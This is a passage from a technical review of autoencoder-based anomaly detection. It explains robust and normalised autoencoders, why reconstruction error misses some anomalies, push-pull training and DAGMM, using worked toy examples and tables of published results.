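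A network may need little exposure to an anomaly's features to copy it well. Several models copied one of Suzuki's carbon stars fairly well. In the model that copied it best, the training spectra with the nearest codes had weaker versions of the same absorption bands, and Suzuki suggests that the network extrapolated from them.

### Robust deep autoencoders

Zhou and Paffenroth designed their robust deep autoencoder to keep anomalies out of the training signal without knowing in advance which inputs are anomalous. They started from robust PCA, which writes a data table X as L + S, where L lies in a low-dimensional subspace and S has few non-zero entries. They replaced the subspace with a nonlinear autoencoder, so L becomes the part of the data that the autoencoder can copy (the C in the formula given earlier). S holds the rest, and λ sets the penalty on it.

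Finding S requires a trained autoencoder, and training the autoencoder properly requires S. The algorithm therefore alternates:

1. Subtract the current S from X and train the autoencoder on the remainder, L, for a few epochs. S starts at zero, so the first round uses all the data.
2. Replace L with its rebuilt version and set S = X − L, which moves every reconstruction error into S.
3. Shrink S and return to step 1, until L + S is close to X or stops changing.

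The shrinking step depends on the penalty. The l1 penalty, which suits scattered bad pixels, moves each entry of S towards zero by λ and sets entries with magnitude below λ to zero. With λ = 1, the errors 3, −0.4 and 0.8 become 2, 0 and 0.

To detect anomalous images, the l2,1 penalty reduces the length of each image's row of errors by λ. With λ = 1, the row (3, 4) shrinks from length 5 to length 4 and becomes (2.4, 3.2), while a row of length 1 or less becomes zero. The images whose rows stay nonzero are the anomalies. In the next round, the autoencoder trains on those images with most of their oddities subtracted, so learning the oddities reduces its error less.

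The 2017 experiments all used handwritten digits. In one, Zhou and Paffenroth corrupted between 10 and 350 of the 784 pixels in each image, trained a plain and a robust autoencoder on the corrupted images, and passed the codes to a classifier. Between about 80 and 300 corrupted pixels, the plain autoencoder's codes led to error rates up to 30% higher than the robust autoencoder's. With fewer than about 50 the two performed similarly, and above 300 both failed. The experiment measured how useful the codes were under noise, not how well either autoencoder detected anomalies.

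The anomaly detection test used 4,859 fours mixed with 265 other digits. The robust autoencoder reached an F1 score of 0.64, against 0.37 for isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest of the data. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are anomalies with the share of anomalies flagged. If both shares were 0.64, the detector would find about 170 of the 265 anomalies and raise about 95 false alarms.

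Zhou and Paffenroth chose λ by F1 score, which requires labels that an unsupervised method is supposed to do without, although they tuned isolation forest the same way. They also didn't test a plain autoencoder on this task, so we can't tell from the result whether the split into L and S improves on ordinary reconstruction error.

The method also needs anomalies to be a small minority. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states the assumption that normal inputs are much more frequent and share a common concept. If sixty crooked labels resemble one another closely enough, the autoencoder may learn them in the first round, before S contains anything.

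### Later ways to clean the training data

*Probabilistic Robust Autoencoders for Outlier Detection* (2021) drops whole samples instead of subtracting errors from them. It attaches a switch to every sample, 1 for normal and 0 for outlier, and learns the switches together with the network. *Robust Autoencoders for Collective Corruption Removal* considers dropping S and training with an l1 loss. It argues that a linear autoencoder trained this way is very unlikely to recover clean data, because its output is only a linear recombination of the corrupted data, so any success has to come from the nonlinear layers.

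Beggel and colleagues use an adversarial autoencoder, in which an additional network pushes the codes towards a chosen distribution, here a two-dimensional Gaussian. In each of ten rounds, they exclude the roughly 2% of training images with the most outlying codes and train on the rest. Finally, they take the excluded images that the autoencoder copies worst and train it to copy them even less accurately.

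With 1% contamination, balanced accuracy on the contaminating class was as follows:

| Normal class and anomaly | Plain autoencoder | Adversarial autoencoder | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and twos | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| T-shirts and boots | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| T-shirts and pullovers | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Refinement clearly helps with pullovers, which look much like T-shirts. In the other two rows, most of the gain comes from the adversarial autoencoder before any refinement. That network also had a code of two numbers instead of 32, was trained for fewer epochs, and scored inputs by their codes as well as their errors, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the gain.

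Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, object that robust training methods are tied to one architecture and that most need to know the contamination rate. They instead clean the data first, so that any detector can train on what remains. Their method trains an autoencoder for only ten iterations, because normal and anomalous inputs still behave differently early in training. After each iteration, it records the cosine similarity between every input and its reconstruction, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It then computes a single number for how unevenly each input's similarity changed, and removes the inputs whose numbers an isolation forest flags as unusual.

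Across eight detectors and ten data sets, this raised F1 by 11.2% on average. It worked poorly on heavily contaminated data and had trouble separating the two groups in one collection of network traffic. Cosine similarity also misses errors that change only the scale of an input. If the autoencoder reconstructs (100, 100) as (10, 10), the similarity is still 1.

The method also removes normal inputs when the training set is clean. Masakuna and colleagues report that it keeps at least 90% of the normal inputs, but the ones it discards are unlikely to be a random sample. If they are rare but legitimate cases, the final autoencoder never learns to copy them and may flag them when they appear again.

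## Why autoencoders copy some anomalies well, and what has been tried against it

Even after training on clean data, an autoencoder may accurately copy inputs that lie far from all of that data, which Bouman and Heskes call out-of-bounds reconstruction. In the worst case, the anomaly's reconstruction error is no higher than the lowest error in the training set, so any threshold low enough to flag the anomaly also flags every training input.

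### Zero error at any distance

The cold-store reading (40, 40), which PCA copied exactly, is one case of a general result. Take data with mean zero, and let the columns of V be the d directions that PCA keeps. Any mixture of those directions has the form a = Vc, where c is a list of d numbers. Its rebuilt version is

VVᵀa = VVᵀVc = Vc = a,

because VᵀV is the identity matrix. The error is therefore zero whatever numbers c contains.

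Some of these points must also lie far from the data. Bouman and Heskes show this by moving a point outwards within the subspace from the outer edge of the projected training data, which increases its distance from every training point. More simply, the training set is finite, so all its points lie within some radius R of the mean. A point in the subspace at distance R + δ from the mean is then at least δ from each of them, and δ can be as large as you like.

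A linear autoencoder at its minimum has the same combined map, VVᵀ, so the same proof applies. The inputs with zero error form a subspace that extends without limit in every direction the code keeps, and each extra number in the code adds a direction. Someone who knows the network's weights could deliberately pick an input from this subspace.

### ReLU and sigmoid networks on two-dimensional data

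Most current networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Suppose the toy autoencoder that averages pairs has a ReLU on its code. Its training codes run from 0 to 10, so the ReLU doesn't change them. The autoencoder still reconstructs every point on the positive half of the diagonal exactly, including the anomaly (100, 100). But points on the negative half now get the code 0 and come back as (0, 0), which gives (−100, −100) a mean squared error of 10,000.

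Larger ReLU networks have a similar weakness. They are linear as long as the same units stay active, and far enough out in any direction, no more units switch on or off. If the decoder happens to undo the encoder there, errors can stay low a long way out. Often it does so only roughly, so the error grows slowly with distance instead of staying at zero.

Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders that compress each two-dimensional point to a single number, using 100 points per group, and mapped the reconstruction error across the plane. When the data formed a single round cloud, a ReLU network copied points almost perfectly in a region well outside the data, with lower errors there than in much of the area that the normal points occupied. When the data followed a banana-shaped curve, these regions were larger, even in a deeper network with up to 100 units in a layer.

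Sigmoid units level off at both ends, so their output cannot keep rising or falling with the input. On the single cloud, a sigmoid network copied points along the length of the data but not beyond it. With two separate clouds, it also produced a band of low error between them, where the units responsible for each cloud overlapped. Errors in this band were lower than those of many, but not all, normal points. Sigmoids also make deep networks hard to train, because the training signal fades as it passes back through units that have levelled off.

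Interpolation, the copying of anomalies that lie between groups of normal data, does not depend on the type of unit. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, attribute it to the smoothness of the encoder and decoder. As the code moves from one group to the other, the decoder's output has to cross the gap along an unbroken path, and inputs near that path can get low errors. In their example with two clusters, anomalies between the clusters had lower errors than some normal points. Similarly, an autoencoder trained only on one-litre and five-litre cans might well copy a three-litre can.

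### Non-digits built from the code

To test image networks, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They laid a grid over the plane of codes, decoded each grid point into an image, and passed that image through the autoencoder. Near the code (−4.2, −5.2), away from the training digits, they found an image with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. The image shares some features with the training digits but does not resemble any of them.

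They repeated the test with the digits 0 and 1. This time the best-copied image lay between the two groups and mixed features of both. Its error was 0.022, compared with a training minimum of 1.61. (These figures are presumably sums over pixels, since a mean squared error cannot exceed 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.)

The size of these gaps probably overstates the danger. The decoder produced the test images, so they lack the irregular pen strokes that a two-number code cannot record and that raise the error on every real digit. An anomaly that arises by accident would usually contain such detail too. The experiment shows that blind spots exist and that someone with access to the network can find them, but it does not measure how often ordinary anomalies fall into one.

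Some regions of low error are also desirable. At the edge of the 1s, where there were few training codes, the decoder produced a diagonal 1, which is uncommon but legitimate. A detector that could copy only its training examples would reject it. The ability to generalise makes an autoencoder usable on new normal inputs, but also lets it copy anomalies.

Bouman and Heskes found that the failure appeared only in some runs, depending on the random seed and on which digits they chose as normal. In some runs, a region of low error vanished after one epoch and came back after the next. Even so, a user without labelled anomalies cannot tell a sound network from a faulty one. They recommend searching the space of codes for blind spots after training. A grid search is enough when the code has two numbers. For longer codes they suggest a gradient-based search, although it can miss blind spots.

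### Familiar parts and simple images

Real anomalies can also get low reconstruction errors. Yoon and colleagues trained autoencoders on nine of the ten digits and treated the tenth as the anomaly. The AUROC averaged 0.677 over the ten choices of anomalous digit. It was 0.537, close to chance, when the anomaly was 9, and 0.131 when it was 1, so a 1 usually had a lower error than a normal digit.

Their explanation is that the network copies an image part by part. A 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9, so a network that can draw the strokes of both can also draw a 9. To test this, they trained the network on all ten digits and made anomalies from pieces of digits. The AUROC was 0.523 for digits with the top or bottom half blanked out, and 0.761 for the top of one digit joined to the bottom of another. The autoencoder apparently learns to copy each part but not which parts belong together.

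Autoencoders fail even more severely on simple images. When Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the CIFAR-10 photographs, its AUROC was 0.175 on house numbers and 0.006 on squares of uniform grey, which means it usually copied these anomalies with less error than normal CIFAR-10 images. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* calls this complexity bias, where anomalies are easier to copy because they are simpler than the training data.

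Blurring a photograph also makes it simpler. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 video frames, using the ready-made variational autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The encoder in this type of network outputs a distribution over codes, which training pulls towards a standard bell curve. The team measured copying by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for better copies and rises by 10 decibels when the squared error falls to a tenth. The network averaged 27.59 decibels on the clean frames and 37.01 on the most blurred versions, where its squared error was roughly nine times smaller. The AUROC was 0.035. Blurred frames are copied better because the network loses fine detail, and they contain little of it.

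A plain autoencoder trained on 8,693 clean photographs failed in a different way, by copying blurred frames almost as well as clean ones. It copied the clean frames at 63.04 decibels and the most blurred ones at 62.72, so its errors hardly distinguished them (AUROC 0.572). Its code held three-quarters as many numbers as the image, which left enough room to copy almost any image.

### A learned range can be too wide or too narrow

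Yamaç and colleagues describe these failures in terms of the learned range, the set of all outputs the autoencoder can produce. If the network maps each input to the nearest point in that set, the reconstruction error is the distance from the input to the set. Real networks need not do this, so the distance is only a lower bound on the error.

Suppose a building has three pumps, A, B and C, and each input lists their flows in that order. Normally either A or B runs alone, so normal inputs lie on two lines, (t, 0, 0) and (0, t, 0). The table gives the distance from each of three inputs to each of three ranges an autoencoder could learn.

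| Input | Plane containing both lines | The two lines only | The point both lines share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0), normal | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| (4, 4, 0), A and B both run | 0 | 4 | 5.7 |
| (0, 0, 4), C runs | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the autoencoder's range is the plane, it misses the case in which both pumps run. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness, after the join, the smallest flat space that contains all the groups. If the range is only the shared point, the autoencoder cannot reproduce normal variation, and the normal input (5, 0, 0) scores higher than the anomaly (0, 0, 4). If the range is the two lines, the autoencoder separates normal inputs from both anomalies. This is also the best range that covers all normal data, because adding points to a set can never increase the distance to it.

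A linear autoencoder cannot learn only the two lines, because its outputs always form a flat subspace, and the smallest one that contains both lines is the plane. A nonlinear network can, but the reconstruction loss does not favor the lines over the plane.

The range becomes too narrow when the code is too small. Suppose three machines contribute equal amounts of data. Temperature has variance 4 on all of them, and each machine also has its own sensor, which has variance 9 on that machine and reads zero for the other two. In the pooled data, each sensor's variance is only 9/3 = 3, and it would be smaller still with more machines. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code therefore keeps the temperature and discards the sensor readings, even though a machine's own sensor accounts for most of the variation on that machine. Yamaç and colleagues call this meet preference because the network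 keeps what the groups have in common.

Experiments on toy data with two groups confirmed both failures. A linear network with a two-number code learned the plane and had an AUROC of 0.456. With a one-number code, it copied everything badly and had an AUROC of 0.422. A ReLU network with a two-number code closely fit only the two groups and had an AUROC of 1.000.

They also repeated Bouman and Heskes's experiment with the digits 4, 5 and 7, but used the other seven digits as anomalies instead of constructed images. The AUROC was 0.866, so the network detected real anomalous digits fairly well even though it copies some anomalies well. Lengthening the code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC to 0.893. This suggests that the short code lost some normal variation, a problem that the constructed images did not reveal.

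### The identity shortcut

Another common explanation is that the autoencoder learns the identity map, which returns every input unchanged. Bouman and Heskes trace this "identical shortcut" to three papers from 2022 and 2023. They also cite a reply by Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), who show that a sufficiently small code prevents this shortcut.

The shortcut does seem to explain some failures. The photograph autoencoder with the very large code came close to an identity map. Yoon and colleagues found the same with a three-number code for two-dimensional data. They also varied the code length for the test with 9 as the anomaly:

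| Numbers in the code | AUROC of the plain autoencoder |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.626 |
| 4 | 0.748 |
| 8 | 0.825 |
| 16 | 0.614 |
| 64 | 0.506 |

We would expect the shortcut to cause the decline above eight numbers, but the decline doesn't require a full identity map. One of their digit autoencoders copied black squares and letters from other alphabets but failed to copy a shirt.

An autoencoder with a small code can still copy anomalies accurately, although Cai and colleagues are right that a small code rules out the identity map. The cold-store PCA has a one-number code for two readings, so it cannot be the identity map, but it still copies (40, 40) exactly. Bouman and Heskes used a two-number code for their digits to rule out the identity map, and they still found the blind spots.

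*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, by the CMS Collaboration at CERN, gives an example from particle physics in which the anomalies were not built from the decoder. The collaboration trained an autoencoder on eight measured features of simulated jets, which are sprays of particles, from collisions that produce top quarks. The anomalies were simulated jets in which some of the particles were invisible dark matter. With a six-number code, the AUROC rose early in training, then fell to about 0.5 as the error on the normal jets reached its minimum. Codes of two to five numbers gave similar results.

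Shortening the code therefore only partly solves the problem, and the right length is hard to find. A code of eight numbers worked best for detecting 9s, but a user without labelled 9s could not have known that.

### Memory modules

Gong and colleagues (2019) proposed a memory-augmented autoencoder, which stores a set of typical normal codes during training. The decoder receives a combination of the stored codes that resemble the input's code, rather than the input's code itself.

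This can prevent copying far from the data. Suppose the toy autoencoder stores the codes 0, 5 and 10 and mixes them with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. No mixture can exceed 10, so (100, 100) comes back as (10, 10) at best, with a mean squared error of 8,100. But mixtures can take any value from 0 to 10, so if the normal data formed two groups, the autoencoder could still copy an anomaly that lies between them.

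Using only the nearest stored code would fix this problem, but it would also make the reconstruction of normal inputs less accurate. The point (3, 3) would then be reconstructed as (5, 5), with an error of 4. A larger memory would reduce such errors, but it would also allow more anomalies to be reconstructed well. Bouman and Heskes say that the memory severely reduces the ability to reconstruct, and Yoon and colleagues warn of large errors on normal inputs.

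Yoon and colleagues could not test the memory-augmented autoencoder because its training code had not been released, so they tested a vector-quantised autoencoder, which also allows only a finite set of codes. Its average AUROC in the held-out digit test was 0.736, compared with 0.677 for the plain autoencoder. It still scored only 0.272 on the digit 1 and 0.596 on the digit 9, so limiting the codes does not stop the network from recombining familiar strokes.

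### Normalised autoencoders

Yoon and colleagues' own remedy is to turn the reconstruction error into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−error(x)/T) / Ω.

T is a constant called the temperature, and Ω is the number that makes the total probability equal 1. Since the total is fixed, the network cannot give high density to every input. If it copies anomalies well, less probability remains for the training data.

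Training maximises the density of the training data. Each step lowers the error on training inputs and raises it on samples drawn from p. These samples tend to come from regions of low error, so they are likely to include anomalies that the network copies well, and the next step makes those copies worse. The two effects balance when the samples have the same distribution as the training data. Ranking inputs by error is then the same as ranking them by density, and the reconstruction and density hypotheses coincide.

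For linear networks, one can calculate the result exactly. If the code for the cold-store data has two numbers, a plain linear autoencoder would copy every input exactly. A normalised one must have some error in every direction, because the density would never fall off along a direction with zero error, and the total probability would be infinite. Yoon and colleagues show that the best solution is a bell curve with the covariance of the training data. With T = 1, one network that achieves this keeps seven-eighths of the variation along the diagonal and half of that across it.

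| Reading | Squared error under PCA | Normalised copy | Squared error of that copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3), normal | 2 | (4, 3) | 1 |
| (4, −4), the thermometers disagree | 32 | (2, −2) | 8 |
| (40, 40), the cooling has failed | 0 | (35, 35) | 50 |

Both anomalies now score higher than the normal reading. The price is that the network deliberately copies everything slightly wrong.

Nobody can compute Ω directly for a deep network, so training depends on the samples. Yoon and colleagues draw them by starting from a point and repeatedly stepping towards lower error, with a little random noise added. A standard shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts from training inputs and takes only a few steps, so it never reaches a distant blind spot. With contrastive divergence, the average AUROC on held-out digits was 0.679, almost the same as the plain autoencoder's.

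They instead search among the codes first, decode the result, and start from there, because the inputs an autoencoder copies well tend to lie near the decoder's outputs. This resembles the search Bouman and Heskes used to find their non-digits, but this one takes place during training, and the network corrects what the search finds. The average rose to 0.955.

| Held-out digit | Plain autoencoder | Normalised autoencoder |
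|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.919 |
| 4 | 0.661 | 0.949 |
| 7 | 0.542 | 0.975 |
| 9 | 0.537 | 0.934 |
| Average of all ten | 0.677 | 0.955 |

The same method raised the AUROC for grey squares among photographs from 0.006 to 0.963, and for house numbers from 0.175 to 0.920. These gains are strong evidence that it suppresses the copying of real anomalies, including simple ones.

The normalised autoencoder is also sensitive to its settings. In shorter runs with the digit 9 as the anomaly, the AUROC was 0.957 when the codes lay on a sphere and 0.662 when they did not. Without ordinary training beforehand, it was only 0.552. The normalised autoencoder did worse than the plain one with codes of two, four or eight numbers (0.723 against 0.825 at eight), and better only with codes of 16 or more. Perhaps a very small code leaves the network too little freedom to reconstruct anomalies badly while still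 reconstructing normal digits well.

### The Wasserstein version

The CMS Collaboration tried the normalised autoencoder on its jets and found that training could fail in two ways. The loss is the average error on training inputs minus the average error on samples. In one failure, the training error stops falling, but the network keeps lowering the loss by raising the error on samples, and eventually both averages grow without limit.

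A loss that penalises a difference between the averages in either direction prevented this. But after about 4,000 epochs the AUROC began to fall even though the averages still matched. Suppose the normal data lie between 0 and 10 and the network copies everything between 0 and 20 equally well. Samples from 10 to 20 then have the same average error as the training data, so the loss does not penalise them.

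*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* therefore compares the positions of the training points and the samples instead of their errors. Training minimises the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. If the training points are at 2 and 8 and the samples at 2 and 18, the distance is (0 + 10)/2 = 5, whatever the errors are.

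On the jets, this version trained stably and matched or beat the earlier normalised autoencoders. The Wasserstein distance on held-out normal jets was lowest when the AUROC was highest, so a user can decide when to stop training without needing anomalies. The method worked equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input. In that case the training objective alone kept the network from copying everything, which is further evidence against relying on the bottleneck.

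The distance calculation takes about 90% of the training time, and training can be up to ten times slower than with the earlier version when batches are large. Scoring new inputs takes no extra time. A bigger uncertainty is whether the method works on images. The jets had only eight features, which physicists had chosen for their meaning, whereas distances between raw pixels can be misleading.

Neither version comes with a proof that it removes every blind spot. Training can correct only the regions that the samples reach, and in practice the sampler takes a limited number of steps.

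### Push-pull training

Yamaç and colleagues choose the unwanted inputs in advance. They take a normal input x, add a disturbance to get x′, and pass x′ through the autoencoder to get an output y. The loss is

d(y, x) + max(0, α·d(x′, x) − d(y, x′)),

where d is a distance and α sets how strong the push is. The first term pulls the output towards the clean input. The second pushes it away from the disturbed one until it is at least α times as far away as x is. They also keep the ordinary reconstruction loss on undisturbed inputs.

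In the toy example, let x = (3, 3), x′ = (1, 5) and α = 1. The distance between the two points is about 2.8. An output of (3, 3) gives a loss of 0, while copying (1, 5) exactly makes each term about 2.8, for a total loss of about 5.7.

Yamaç and colleagues prove that the error on x′ is at least α·d(x′, x) minus whatever push penalty remains after training. The guarantee applies only to the disturbances sampled in training. If these all move points off the diagonal, nothing prevents the network from copying (100, 100). Small disturbances along the diagonal would be harmful because they turn (3, 3) into (4, 4), which is also normal and should be copied. Although the method needs no labelled anomalies, the user has to choose disturbances that move points outside the normal data, which requires some idea of what an anomaly looks like.

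Their digit experiment shows how much each component contributes:

| Version, with 4, 5 and 7 as normal digits | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Two-number code | 0.866 |
| Nine-number code | 0.893 |
| Nine-number code with push-pull | 0.897 |
| The same, plus a second stage | 0.909 |
| The same, plus a sparsity penalty | 0.928 |
| The same, plus masking | 0.929 |

The second stage is another autoencoder that works on the codes of the first and also trains with push-pull. Training applies a sparsity penalty to the codes and masks parts of the input.

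Push-pull on its own added only 0.004, no more than the variation between random seeds. Setting α to 0 leaves only the pull, which makes the network a denoising autoencoder, and this scored 0.895. A second stage that trained on reconstruction alone added nothing, so push-pull seems to matter mainly in the second stage. The gain from that stage also depended on which digits were normal. The AUROC rose from 0.722 to 0.816 for a set of seven digits that excluded 1, but only from 0.921 to 0.922 for a set of five that included 1.

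Even then, the method missed many anomalies. Yamaç and colleagues flagged an image if either its reconstruction error or the second stage's change to its code exceeded a threshold. They set thresholds that flagged about 5% of normal digits. They caught about 60% of the 1s, mostly through the change to the code, but missed 87% of the 9s. They attribute the missed 9s to the pixel distance, under which a 9 is too close to the normal digits.

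The method did much better on degraded photographs. An autoencoder with push-pull copied clean video frames at 43.42 decibels and the most blurred ones at 30.51. Its AUROC was 0.9985, compared with 0.572 for the plain autoencoder. The training disturbances included several artificial kinds of blur, so the guarantee at least covers similar cases. On the lightest blur, however, push-pull had an AUROC of only 0.608, lower than the plain autoencoder's 0.727.

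Rain and underwater images are a harder test because the training disturbances included neither. The average AUROC was 0.946 for rain and 0.967 for underwater images, so some of the benefit seems to extend beyond the sampled disturbances. But the clean images in these tests came from a different, very high-resolution collection, so the detector may partly have responded to differences in content or sharpness. When Yamaç and colleagues tested one set of motion-blurred images, the AUROC was 0.947 against clean versions of the same frames and 0.998 against the high-resolution collection. The rain and underwater results are therefore probably somewhat too high.

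## The density hypothesis: anomalies lie where normal data are sparse

Under the density hypothesis, an input x is anomalous if p(x) < τ, where p is the probability density of the normal data and τ is a threshold. No normal readings lie near the cold-store reading (40, 40), so it is an anomaly by this definition, even though PCA reconstructs it exactly. Detectors usually score inputs by −log p(x), which is higher where normal data are sparser.

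One way to estimate p is kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump at every training point and adds up the bumps. Aarrestad, van Beekveld and colleagues (2021), in *The Dark Machines Anomaly Score Challenge*, used this method among others to look for unusual events in simulated particle collisions. Each collision had about 100 features, and even a billion examples are spread very thinly over 100 dimensions, so they reduced the features to between two and ten numbers before estimating the density. An autoencoder's code is also a short summary of its input, which makes it a natural place to estimate density.

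### The energy of a Gaussian mixture

A Gaussian mixture describes data as K groups, each with the shape of a bell curve. Group k has a share φₖ of the data, a centre μₖ and a covariance Cₖ, which records how widely the group spreads in each direction. The energy of a code z is

E(z) = −log Σₖ φₖ · exp(−½ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)) / √|2πCₖ|.

The product (z − μₖ)ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the code to the group's centre. The exponential converts it to a value that is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 further out. Dividing by the square root of the determinant |2πCₖ|, which grows with the group's spread, gives each group a total probability of 1, so wider groups have lower peaks. The energy is the negative logarithm of the sum over groups, each weighted by its share. With a single group, only the Mahalanobis distance varies between inputs, so the energy ranks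 them by this distance from the centre.

Suppose half the houses in a town are terraced, with an average price of £300,000 and a standard deviation of £1,000. The other half are villas, with an average of £1,000,000 and a standard deviation of £100,000. With prices in units of £1,000, the energies are as follows.

| Price | Position | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| £300,000 | Centre of the terraces | 1.6 |
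| £303,000 | 3 standard deviations above the terraces | 6.1 |
| £330,000 | 30 above the terraces, 6.7 below the villas | 28.7 |
| £1,000,000 | Centre of the villas | 6.2 |
| £1,200,000 | 2 standard deviations above the villas | 8.2 |

The house at £330,000 belongs to neither group, and its energy is by far the highest.

### How DAGMM works

AutoOD's density term comes from DAGMM, a detector that Zong and colleagues introduced in *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. Earlier detectors first compressed the data and then fitted a density to the result. Zong and colleagues objected that compression trained for a separate objective may discard information needed to estimate the density, so DAGMM trains both steps together.

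DAGMM's compression network is an autoencoder that maps each input x to a code and a reconstruction x̂. DAGMM appends two measures of reconstruction error to the code, the relative distance ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖ and the cosine similarity between x and x̂, and estimates the density of the resulting vector z.

With the toy autoencoder that averages pairs, the lists look like this:

| Input | Code | Relative distance | Cosine similarity |
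|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), normal | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 5), anomaly | 3 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| (100, 100), anomaly | 100 | 0 | 1 |

Each anomaly differs from the normal inputs in at least one column, so a density over all three columns can separate both anomalies from the normal inputs. Li and colleagues compute the energy from the code alone. This gives (1, 5) the same energy as (3, 3), so they need the separate reconstruction distance to tell the two apart.

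The estimation network is a second, small network that takes z and outputs K membership probabilities that add up to 1. DAGMM computes each group's share as its average membership over a batch of training inputs, and its centre and covariance as the mean and covariance of z, weighted by membership. Expectation-maximisation, the classical way to fit a mixture, alternates between guessing memberships and updating the groups. DAGMM instead predicts the memberships in one pass, which lets the training signal from the energy reach the encoder directly.

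Training minimises

average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ · average of E(z) + λ₂ · P,

where P adds up 1/(variance) over every feature of every group. Zong and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.1 and λ₂ to 0.005. After training, the energy alone is the anomaly score.

The penalty P guards against groups shrinking to nothing. In the toy table, all normal inputs have a relative distance of exactly 0 and a cosine similarity of exactly 1. Those features have zero variance, so the covariance is singular and the energy formula, which needs its inverse, breaks down. Real autoencoders never copy their inputs perfectly, but these two features vary less as reconstruction improves. Minimizing the energy also favors shrinking, because squeezing the codes together raises their density. In the simplest case, with one group and one feature that the decoder can rescale freely, the energy and the penalty balance at a variance of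 2λ₂/λ₁ = 0.1, so the spread of the codes depends on two hand-picked constants and not on the data.

P can also stay small when the covariance is singular, because it depends only on the variance of each feature. Two perfectly correlated features that each have variance 1 add only 2 to the penalty, although their joint covariance has no inverse.

### Results and reimplementations

In 2018 Zong and colleagues reported improvements in F1 of up to 14% over earlier detectors. One of their main test datasets was KDDCUP, a collection of network connections, about four-fifths of which are attacks. They therefore treated the attacks as normal data and the ordinary connections as anomalies, the reverse of the usual task in intrusion detection.

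They did not release official code, so other groups had to rebuild the method. Alvarez, Verdier and colleagues (2022), in *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, found enough detail in the DAGMM paper to do so and trained each deep method 20 times on normal data. Their F1 scores for DAGMM are close to the original ones on the three data sets both groups used. The last column is for the local outlier factor, a method from 2000 that uses no neural network.

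| Data set | DAGMM, 2018 | DAGMM, rebuilt | Plain autoencoder | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDDCUP (network traffic) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Thyroid (medical) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Arrhythmia (medical) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| NSL-KDD (network traffic) | – | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | – | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

So the original scores can be reproduced, but most of DAGMM's advantage over simpler methods cannot. DAGMM beats the plain autoencoder only on KDDCUP, where nearly every method does well and which Alvarez and colleagues recommend only as a sanity check. It was also less stable on NSL-KDD, where its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.07 between runs, against 0.001 for the plain autoencoder. Alvarez and colleagues gave every method the threshold that maximised its F1, which somewhat inflates all the scores equally.

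Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*, tested DAGMM on 40 tabular data sets with up to 100 settings each, and it ranked in the lower half. They could not explain why, but suspected differences in the experimental environment. The result does not count against density in general, because when they had no anomalies to tune with, the best method on the same data was the distance to the nearest neighbours, which is a rough density estimate.

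Programmers who reimplemented DAGMM ran into the problems one would expect from the formula. An unofficial GitHub version, *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model*, notes that the covariance matrix is sometimes singular and cannot be inverted. It instead uses a Cholesky decomposition, which splits the covariance into triangular factors. This is more numerically stable, but it also fails when the matrix is exactly singular.

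Another version, *tf dagmm*, was for images of 128 by 128 pixels. The original codes had only one or two numbers, too few to rebuild such images, so the programmer gave the autoencoder a longer code and added a layer that compresses it again for the mixture. Feeding the longer code straight into the mixture would have meant estimating many more covariance entries, since a covariance over d features has d(d + 1)/2 of them. Aarrestad and colleagues tried codes of up to 30 numbers, which makes 32 features, with up to eight groups and batches as small as 100 collisions. At those limits, if the memberships are sharp, each group gets about 12 collisions per batch, too few to determine a covariance over 32 features.

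The settings matter even when training runs smoothly. Purohit, Tanabe and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Autoencoding GMM-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Acoustic Signals*, used DAGMM to detect faults in six industrial fans from their sound. They found that accuracy depended heavily on the number of groups and the length of the code, and chose both using only normal recordings. Their tuned DAGMM reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.79 for an autoencoder followed by a separately fitted mixture and 0.66 for reconstruction error alone. They did not report results for an untuned DAGMM, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from joint training and how much from tuning.

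### One threshold for dense and sparse groups

In the town with terraces and villas, a terraced house at £303,000 is unusual, since only about one terrace in 370 is that far from the average terrace price. But its energy is 6.1, lower than the 6.2 of the most typical villa, so any threshold that flags the house also flags every villa. Li and colleagues say the main weakness of density methods is that they perform poorly when some regions of normal data are denser than others.

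This problem gets worse as codes get longer. If one group is five times as wide as another in each of ten directions, its peak density is lower by a factor of 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. Even a code farther from the narrow group's centre than more than 99.95% of that group's members can have a higher density than the centre of the wide group.

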